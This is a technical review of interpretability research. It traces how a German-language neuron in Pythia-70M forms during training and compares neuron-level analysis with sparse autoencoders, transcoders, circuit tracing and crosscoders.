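During the early transition, L3N669 was one of many accurate detectors. At some point in training, 229 neurons, nearly 2% of the model's total, passed an F1 of 0.85. Most peaked around checkpoint 10 and lost much of their accuracy by checkpoint 15 (probably step 5,000). L3N669 is unusual because it kept improving after the others declined and the model's predictions later came to depend on it.

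According to Quirke and colleagues, Ranadive and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Neurons in residual networks that respond systematically to images of one class, such as a particular animal, form early in training and later disappear. The damage from ablating one of these neurons rises and falls with its selectivity, so the network seems to use them while they exist. The temporary German neurons, by contrast, had little individual effect even near their peak. The comparison is also loose because an image classifier has to output the class, whereas Pythia never has to label text as German.

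An F1 of 0.85 does not require a response to context. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the tokens in each language are equally common in both, such as commas and shared word fragments, and that every other token occurs in only one of the two languages. A neuron that depends only on the current token can be active on all German tokens, including the shared ones. It then finds all the German tokens, but it is also active on a fraction *q* of the English ones, so

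$$F_1 = \frac{2}{2+q}$$

If 20% of tokens are shared (*q* = 0.2), the score is 0.91. Such a neuron passes the 0.85 threshold if no more than about 35% of tokens are shared, and it reaches L3N669's early score of 0.9 if no more than about 22% are. It would reach L3N669's final score of 0.97 only if at most about 6% were shared, which is unlikely in text full of commas and full stops. L3N669 may therefore have begun by detecting German tokens and later come to detect German context.

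Many of the 229 detectors may only ever have responded to individual tokens. Michaelov and colleagues found that language models learn word frequencies first and bigrams next, and a model that predicts from bigrams uses only the current token. Since a German token makes another German token likely, a neuron active on German tokens could directly raise the scores of frequent German words. Once the model learned to combine evidence from many tokens, a few context neurons could do this better, and training may have repurposed the other detectors.

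This explanation is easy to test. Neurons in Pythia's first layer can only detect tokens, so one could first count how many of the 229 neurons are in that layer. One could then run the fixed-token test on the other neurons, using commas and shared names, at checkpoint 10 and later.

It is also unclear whether these neurons had learned anything individually. Early in training, the residual stream may vary along only a few strong directions, one of which may separate German from English tokens. Any neuron whose input weights point partly along that direction would then score well. One could check this by testing neurons with random input weights on the same residual stream. If these also reached 0.85 at step 512, the real neurons' accuracy would come from earlier parts of the model, and its later decline would need no special explanation.

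The detectors may have mattered as a group even though ablating any one of them had little effect. For example, suppose 100 neurons together raise the score of the correct German token by 1 and the token has a probability of 0.10. Removing one neuron lowers the score by 0.01 and raises the loss by 0.4%. Removing all 100 lowers the probability to 0.039 and raises the loss by 41%. Quirke and colleagues ablated the neurons individually and plotted the results for every tenth checkpoint. At most one of those points is near the temporary neurons' peak, because most of these neurons had declined again before checkpoint 20. Ablating the whole group at checkpoints 10 to 15 would show whether it helped predict German at the time.

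### Why the connection formed

The trigram loss had already levelled off when the dependence on L3N669 began to grow, and a distinctly German trigram is identifiable as German without the neuron. A benefit from the neuron could still be hard to see, for two reasons.

Quirke and colleagues kept only the trigrams that the intact model predicted well, which left little room for improvement. The model's predictions might have improved more on German n-grams that it still predicted badly at step 20,000.

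The other reason is that a flat loss doesn't show what would have happened without the connection. Pythia-70M is small, and training may have repurposed some of the weights used to predict the trigrams. The German signal could then have kept the trigram loss from rising. One could test this by continuing training from step 20,000 with L3N669 fixed at its English average. If the model ended up with the same loss on the trigrams and on ordinary text as the normally trained model, it did not need the connection. The experiment would also have to search for new German neurons, because another neuron could take over L3N669's role.

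Quirke and colleagues suspect that the German signal reduces interference. If so, it helps on unrelated text that would otherwise cause false responses. The trigram test set contains no such text, so results on it could not show the improvement. The benefit could be considerable even if each false response does very little harm. For example, suppose the opening of a German trigram occurs once in 10 million tokens, and an English phrase causes a false response once in 100,000. There are then 100 false responses for every real one. If each adds only 0.01 bits to the loss, preventing them reduces the total loss by 1 bit for each occurrence of the trigram.

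**Redundancy.** The dependence could also have developed without any benefit, because the two signals always occur together on the trigrams. For example, a later ReLU neuron might have a bias of −1 and two inputs, one for how well the last tokens match the trigram and one for the German signal from L3N669. Both inputs are 1 on the trigram, so the neuron's output there depends only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 2 for the match and 0 for the German signal give the same output as weights of 1 and 1, so training could move from the first pair to the second without changing the trigram loss.

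One possible cause of such a move is weight decay, a technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. It favours many small weights over a few large ones, because the penalty on a weight grows with its square. For example, weights of 1 and 1 have the same total as weights of 2 and 0, but their squares sum to 2 instead of 4. Random fluctuations during training could also shift weight from one input to the other.

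| Weights (match, German) | Trigram in German | Other German text | English phrase that matches by 0.75 | Trigram with L3N669 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 1 → 0 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.75 − 1 → 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

In the second row, as Quirke and colleagues observed, the response to the trigram is unchanged but now depends on L3N669. The false response to the English phrase also disappears, even though weight decay alone might have caused the change. Less interference in the final model would therefore not show that interference was the reason for the connection.

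Intervening in training would be more informative. One could continue training from step 20,000 twice on the same data, once with weight decay and once without. If the trigrams came to depend on L3N669 equally in both runs, weight decay could not be the main cause. Another run could train only on German text from that point, which would remove the English phrases that produce false responses. If the dependence still grew, reducing interference with English could not be the explanation. However, L3N669 might stop detecting German in this run because there would be no other language to distinguish it from.

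Comparing trigrams would take less compute, because it needs no further training. The interference hypothesis predicts that trigrams with many English lookalikes depend most on L3N669. If the model uses the neuron for information about the language, the dependence should be strongest where the first two tokens leave the language uncertain, as "die" does. Redundancy predicts neither pattern in particular. The comparison should use a random sample of frequent German trigrams rather than the 189 selected ones.

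The interference hypothesis has the advantage that it includes a benefit training could select for. But no published measurement yet supports it over redundancy, and the two could have worked together.

### Neurons for grammar in the same models

The German neuron's characteristic response settled long before the effect of ablating it reached its final size. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) followed a different group of neurons through Pythia's checkpoints. They select these "Wasserstein neurons" by the distribution of their pre-activations, the sums that enter the GeLU function. For most neurons, this distribution is roughly a bell curve. The researchers rescale each neuron's sums to mean 0 and variance 1, then measure the Wasserstein distance between their distribution and a standard bell curve. In its simplest form, this is the average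 distance one has to move the values to turn one distribution into the other. A neuron whose rescaled sums are −1 half the time and 1 the other half has a distance of about 0.54.

Kong and colleagues traced the 1% of neurons in the second MLP layer with the greatest distance at the end of training back through earlier checkpoints. Their distance rose sharply within the first 25,000 steps, by which point the most extreme ones were already distinct from the rest. Their weights also changed more than average early on and then settled. The greater the group's average distance at a checkpoint, the better the model did on a test that pairs grammatical sentences with slightly different ungrammatical ones.

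To test whether models use these neurons, the researchers set only the neurons' negative pre-activations to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, doing this to 2% of the neurons doubled perplexity, adding one bit of loss per token. Doing it to 1% of the neurons harmed grammar much more than doing it to enough other neurons to raise perplexity by the same amount. In Pythia, the intervention did more damage as training went on and the neurons took on their unusual distribution.

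The Wasserstein neurons specialise in the first fifth of training, as does L3N669, which reached its best F1 at about step 20,000. The damage from intervening on the Wasserstein neurons seems to grow as they specialise, while for L3N669 most of that growth came afterwards. The experiments are too different for a close comparison, since the one on L3N669 changes a single neuron and the other changes a whole group in one part of its range.

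The result for negative values is also relevant to the temporary German detectors. GeLU never goes below about −0.17, so a neuron that separates German from English only by its negative sums can have a high F1 even though its activations differ little between the two languages. Ablating one such neuron would have little effect, but ablating a group could still matter, as it does for grammar.

Kong and colleagues started with the neurons that are distinctive at the end of training and looked back, so their method could not have found temporary ones. Quirke and colleagues found the 229 German detectors because they searched every stage. Selecting the most extreme 1% of neurons at each checkpoint would show whether many early Wasserstein neurons also lose their special role. Kong and colleagues also measured the distributions on English Wikipedia text, where a German neuron would hardly vary.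 On an equal mixture of German and English, L3N669 might well have two separate peaks and count as a Wasserstein neuron too.

Attention heads can also change roles during training. The first-layer head in Wang and colleagues' model, for example, went from predicting multigrams to closing brackets. A component's early specialisation is therefore an unreliable guide to what it does at the end of training.

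### Repeating the timeline on other runs

All the evidence on how the German circuit forms comes from a single training run of Pythia-70M, but anyone could repeat the whole timeline using the checkpoints from the nine other public runs. The search for German neurons should cover every checkpoint, as the original did, to also find neurons that are accurate for only part of training.

If a German neuron appears early in all ten runs and the trigrams come to depend on it later, this model regularly learns in that order. If the dependence is strong in some runs and absent in others with equally low loss, the model evidently doesn't need it, and redundancy becomes more likely. Random fluctuations should make the amount of dependence vary between runs, so a similar increase in every run would point to a consistent cause, such as interference or weight decay.

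The other runs could also show what distinguishes detectors that last. In the original run, L3N669 was one of many candidates at step 512. It may have had an advantage from the start, for example because it was in a middle layer, late enough to receive combined evidence from many tokens and early enough for two more layers to use its output. Position probably matters if the lasting detectors in the other runs are also in layer 3, but chance may play a larger part if they are spread over several layers.

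Larger models need a separate test because they have more neurons and so may have less need to control interference. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examines when circuits and their components emerge in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. The same design would work for German trigrams. If models connect German detection to trigrams to reduce interference, the trigrams should depend less on German detection in larger models, provided that those models represent them with less superposition. The test would have to ablate all of a larger model's German neurons together, since they may compensate for one another.

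## Whether the single neuron is the right unit

Quirke and colleagues write that late-layer neurons recognise German n-grams, but also that contextual n-grams "are not aligned with the neuron basis", so no single neuron corresponds to any one n-gram.

Both statements hold if the late neurons share these n-grams, as other neurons in Pythia share compound words. Each late neuron would then respond to several German n-grams while L3N669 is active, and only a combination of neurons would identify a particular n-gram.

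Ablating the 4,096 neurons in layers 4 and 5 one at a time would show how many of them each of the 189 trigrams depends on. If a typical trigram depended mostly on one neuron, the neuron would be a good unit. If ablating each of several dozen neurons slightly worsened the model's prediction of the trigram, a direction (a fixed combination of neurons) would describe it better. Quirke and colleagues don't report such a test, so no measurement supports their remark about the neuron basis.

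### Over a hundred features for "the"

Sparse autoencoders look for such directions. Bricken and colleagues trained them on a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. Each autoencoder approximates the vector *x* of neuron activations at a position by

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(w_i\cdot(x-b)+\beta_i\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i* and $f_i$ is its activation. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a multiple of the sum of all the $f_i$, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary. The dictionaries in this study ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, or up to 256 for every neuron.

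The number of token-in-context features surprised the researchers. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. Another feature predicts the "19" in "COVID-19", much as an entry in a trigram table would. Another is for "prime factors". In Pythia-70M, the neuron for that phrase responds to several unrelated n-grams.

One of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant, roughly, that a unit was quite interpretable. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features, which the rater judged separately at different levels of activation.

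The feature for Arabic script is this model's closest counterpart to L3N669, and no single neuron resembles that feature. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to its direction, and the three largest contributions are negative. The neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues find this natural, because two languages rarely occur in the same place and so can share a neuron with little interference. Gurnee and colleagues had argued that a language should get its own neuron because it occurs with so many n-grams. The two arguments are compatible, since several languages could share a neuron that responds to no n-gram. Features also have to share neurons more in a model with 512 neurons than in one with 12,288.

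Neurons can also have several meanings for reasons other than superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common inputs that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on for only one input, the model predicts that input's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens for the others, for an average loss of ¾ × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits. If the neuron is on for two inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is 1 bit, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

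Token-in-context features also occur in deeper models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from its interpretability team, list features of an 8-layer transformer that respond to a colon in news headings, to "called" spoken in anger, and to the comma between an "if" clause and its consequence. The team was looking for safety-relevant features and compares its labels to a biologist's field notes, so the list does not show how common such features are.

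### How features split

A larger dictionary divides broad features into narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their smallest dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three base64 features. One responds mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. By decoding the third feature's examples, the researchers found that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

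The feature for "the" in mathematical prose splits too. In the smallest dictionary, it raises the scores of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 features has one for "the" in machine learning, which favours "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which favours "quotient" and "subgroup". The splits do not form a tree, because features from one dictionary can also merge in the next.

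Because of splitting, the same activations yield either a token detector or a set of token-in-context features, depending on how many features the researcher allows. The small dictionaries contained features that were active on every occurrence of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These features seemed pointless, because a model could predict what follows a single token without using its MLP. In larger dictionaries, many features for "P" in different contexts replaced the single "P" feature.

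Bricken and colleagues mention that token-in-context features could be treated as a two-dimensional family, with token and context as the coordinates. For 1,000 tokens and 100 contexts, a description could then need only 1,100 entries, one for each token and each context, instead of 100,000, one for each pair. This shorter description is complete only if the effect of each pair is the sum of its token's effect and its context's effect. If "the" in algebra has an effect that neither "the" nor algebra has elsewhere, the pair needs its own entry.

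An autoencoder may produce the pairs even when the effects add up. Suppose the token adds a vector *t* to the activations and the context adds a vector *c*, where the two are perpendicular and have length 1. When both are present, the activations are *t* + *c*. A dictionary with separate features for the two needs activations of 1 and 1, giving a sparsity penalty of 2. A joint feature with direction (*t* + *c*)/√2 needs a single activation of √2, so its penalty is lower, at about 1.41.

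| Input | Neuron activations | Activation of the joint feature |
|---|---|---|
| Token and context | *t* + *c* | 1.41 |
| Token only | *t* | 0 |
| Context only | *c* | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The joint feature has an interaction contrast of 1.41, while the contrast of the neuron activations is exactly zero. A feature for "the" in algebra can therefore pass the 2×2 test even though the model has only added two signals. The feature's effect on the next token also doesn't show whether the model does more than add them. If "the" raises the scores of nouns and an algebra signal raises the scores of algebraic terms, both raise the score of "subgroup". Calculating the contrast on the neurons as well as on the feature is safer.

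### A control with shuffled weights

To see which features depend on training, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of the trained transformer and ran the same procedure on the result. They still found many features for single tokens, including "span", "file" and "nature". Other features were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not make sense of them.

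This is not very surprising, because even with shuffled weights each token has its own embedding and so leaves a distinct pattern in the neurons, which an autoencoder can pick out. Attention also mixes in some information from earlier tokens, which could explain the traces of context. A single-token feature is therefore weak evidence that training has created a token detector. The features for "the" in text on particular subjects are better evidence of learning, since nothing as coherent appeared in the control. However, they may be sums of two signals.

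### Small circuits of neurons

Autoencoders became the usual tool for tracing circuits, on the assumption that a circuit of neurons would be too large to be useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested this assumption on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Let *m* be the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* is

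$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m*(*M*) comes from the intact model, *m*(*C*) from a run with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average, and *m*(∅) from a run with every candidate unit fixed at its average. If these values are 4.5, 4.1 and 0.5, the faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. It should be close to 0, or else other parts of the model can do the same work.

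About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect values on both measures, which matches the autoencoder features. The researchers achieved this partly by building circuits from the neurons themselves. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together, and those circuits were about a hundred times larger. The other improvement came from a more accurate method for estimating each neuron's importance.

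They then traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 important neurons, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing one neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. However, the group for the general idea of a state did not change the model's top answer.

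A circuit can be small even if its neurons have more than one meaning each. A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and a chemical term behaves like a pure plural neuron when the test sentences are all about secretaries and athletes. The result shows that few neurons matter for a given task. This could also be true of "Damen und Herren", even if each neuron involved is also used for fifty other trigrams. The same method could test this by starting from the score of "Herren" and counting the important neurons in layers 4 and 5.

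### Transcoder features that match neurons

A transcoder is related to an autoencoder, but it imitates an MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input, as a sum of a few learned directions. Anthropic described early experiments of this kind in the same notes and said the main advantage is that a feature's input weights apply directly to the residual stream, so one can calculate how strongly an earlier component affects the feature.

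Like a neuron, each transcoder feature has a direction that activates it and a direction that it writes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared these directions with those of neurons, using 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if both of its directions had a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, to those of the same neuron. Chance cannot explain such values, because two random directions in the 2,560-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

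These models use gated neurons, which can have large activations of either sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the positive and the negative side of each neuron as separate units. Two thirds of the way through each model, they found the following shares of neuron features, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Model | Share of the transcoder's features | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
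| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% |

The two columns differ because neuron features are active more than ten times as often as the others. The first column rises because the four Gemma transcoders have the same number of features, while the larger models have more neurons for those features to match.

Neuron features also account for most of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored only about 0.05.

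When the researchers trained pairs of transcoders from different random seeds, many of the features that appeared in both matched single neurons. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of these matched neurons. With a million, only about 22,000 recurred, close to the 20,480 units obtained by counting each neuron in the layer twice. Just under half of those matched neurons, so some features that recur across seeds do not correspond to single neurons.

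By contrast, Bricken and colleagues had found that features recurred across two separately trained transformers better than neurons did, with a median correlation of 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. But they compared activations, and two features can be active on the same tokens while their weights differ, so the choice of what to compare may explain much of the disagreement. Their dictionaries were also much smaller than a million features.

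Neuron features also match their neurons only partly, and are active only about a third as often. When a language model judged examples from the top of the activation range, neurons seemed about as consistent as transcoder features, but they were clearly less consistent over the whole range. The transcoder therefore often isolates the strong, clear part of a neuron's behaviour. Because the analysis keeps only the few dozen strongest activations in a layer at each token, it could miss a context neuron that is moderately active throughout a passage.

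Some features also combine neurons usefully. A prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red" activated three neurons in Gemma 3 4B that each had several meanings. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded only to "red".

### Neurons for topics, directions for bigrams

The matches are rare in early layers, where much of the recognition of short word sequences probably happens. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this recognition separately with 1,500 common two-word phrases. For each phrase, they chose the neuron and the transcoder feature in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best distinguished the phrase from near misses. The text that most strongly activated the chosen feature or neuron contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons.

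The neurons had seemed excellent by the usual score. Probes on eight first-layer neurons averaged an AUC of 0.99, meaning that they ranked a random example with the phrase above a random near miss 99% of the time. The result extends the finding about compound words in Pythia to a larger and more recent model, where neurons also carry the information about a bigram although none of them is a bigram detector.

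The advantage of transcoders depends on how researchers train them. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% with a training method that encourages both broad and narrow features, but 2.6% with the plain method. More neurons also seem to help. In Gemma 4 26B, 20.1% of the chosen neurons passed the test. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP into many small ones and uses a few of them for each token. It has about 90,000 MLP neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. The result fits the idea that n-grams share neurons because neurons are scarce.

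On 113 broader classification tasks, including languages and program code, the order was reversed. The best single neuron in Gemma 3 4B beat the best transcoder feature on 70 tasks, lost on 18 and tied on 25. This fits the German circuit, where one neuron detects the language but no single neuron corresponds to a trigram. As with bigrams, though, a high score does not prove that a neuron is dedicated to the topic.

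### How few tokens can activate a feature

Even when researchers study features instead of neurons, a response that appears to depend on context may not. Ma and colleagues activated many supposed reasoning features just by inserting a few tokens, and they offer a mathematical reason why autoencoders might favour such tokens.

Suppose the activations on reasoning text consist of a fixed cue of size *a*, such as the word "wait", and a varied part of total size *b* spread over *n* other directions. If the autoencoder has a feature for every direction and a sparsity penalty of λ, the best code reduces each activation by λ/2 and sets any activation smaller than that to zero. With *a* = *b* = 1, λ = 0.5 and *n* = 100, the cue's activation falls to 0.75. The varied part has a typical size of 0.1 in each direction, so only about one in 80 of its activations exceeds the cutoff of 0.25. By the theorem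 of Ma and colleagues, the code keeps less than 1.5% of the varied part's energy (the sum of squares), compared with 56% of the cue's.

The argument allows for some context to be preserved. If a model marks German text with one consistent direction, as L3N669 suggests, that direction is itself a strong cue and is not lost. The risk of loss is greatest for contexts that take many forms, such as reasoning or irony.

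The insertion results also apply only to features that Ma and colleagues selected by scoring each passage on the feature's highest activation. A feature active on one "wait" could therefore do as well as one active throughout the passage. Features chosen at random, or neurons chosen token by token as L3N669 was, might give very different results.

If a context feature's activation rises after token insertion, the feature has not necessarily failed. German words are evidence of German, so a good German feature might become active when "und" and "nicht" appear in an English sentence. A fixed-token test on a later comma would be more informative, because a feature that responds only to the inserted words will be inactive there, while one that tracks the language may still be active. The prediction is simpler for a token-in-context feature. Inserting "the" into a novel should not activate the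 feature for "the" in algebra.

### Following features through training

Neurons are easier to track through training than dictionary features, because a neuron such as L3N669 is the same unit of the network at every checkpoint. If researchers train a new dictionary for each checkpoint, a feature may disappear because the model has changed or only because the new dictionary divides the activations differently.

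Crosscoders reduce this problem by learning one set of features for several checkpoints, where each feature has a separate direction at each checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied them to pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints, including those after about 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Comparing a feature's effect at each checkpoint shows whether the feature belongs to one stage of training or persists.

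Features for particular tokens tended to come first. Later features covered whole grammatical groups, such as nouns derived from verbs (like "destruction"). This development continued after accuracy had levelled off. Between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens, many simple or uninterpretable features faded while grammar detectors became stronger.

The earliest of these checkpoints corresponds to about step 512, when Pythia-70M probably had most of its temporary German neurons. Both studies found early units that later lost their role. The continued change after accuracy levelled off also resembles the German circuit, in which the model's trigram predictions came to depend on L3N669 long after it could make them. But the crosscoder results concern grammar, and two or three checkpoints can show only that a feature faded, not when or how suddenly.

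A more abstract feature does not necessarily depend more on context, either. A detector of nouns derived from verbs could depend on the current token alone and have a longer list of triggers than a detector of "destruction". The results therefore support the view that features for single tokens form before features for groups of tokens. Showing that token detectors form before context features would require running the fixed-token test on the features at each checkpoint.

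The method itself may exaggerate how much early features fade. When the checkpoints were further apart, the crosscoders had more dead features and reconstructed the activations less accurately, raising the model's loss by about 0.35, compared with mostly less than 0.2 for closer checkpoints. A feature that the crosscoder represents poorly at the later checkpoint could seem to have faded.

A crosscoder for the last two layers of Pythia-70M, trained on checkpoints from steps 512, 20,000 and 90,000, could help show whether the trigram features that depend on L3N669 late in training already existed at step 512.
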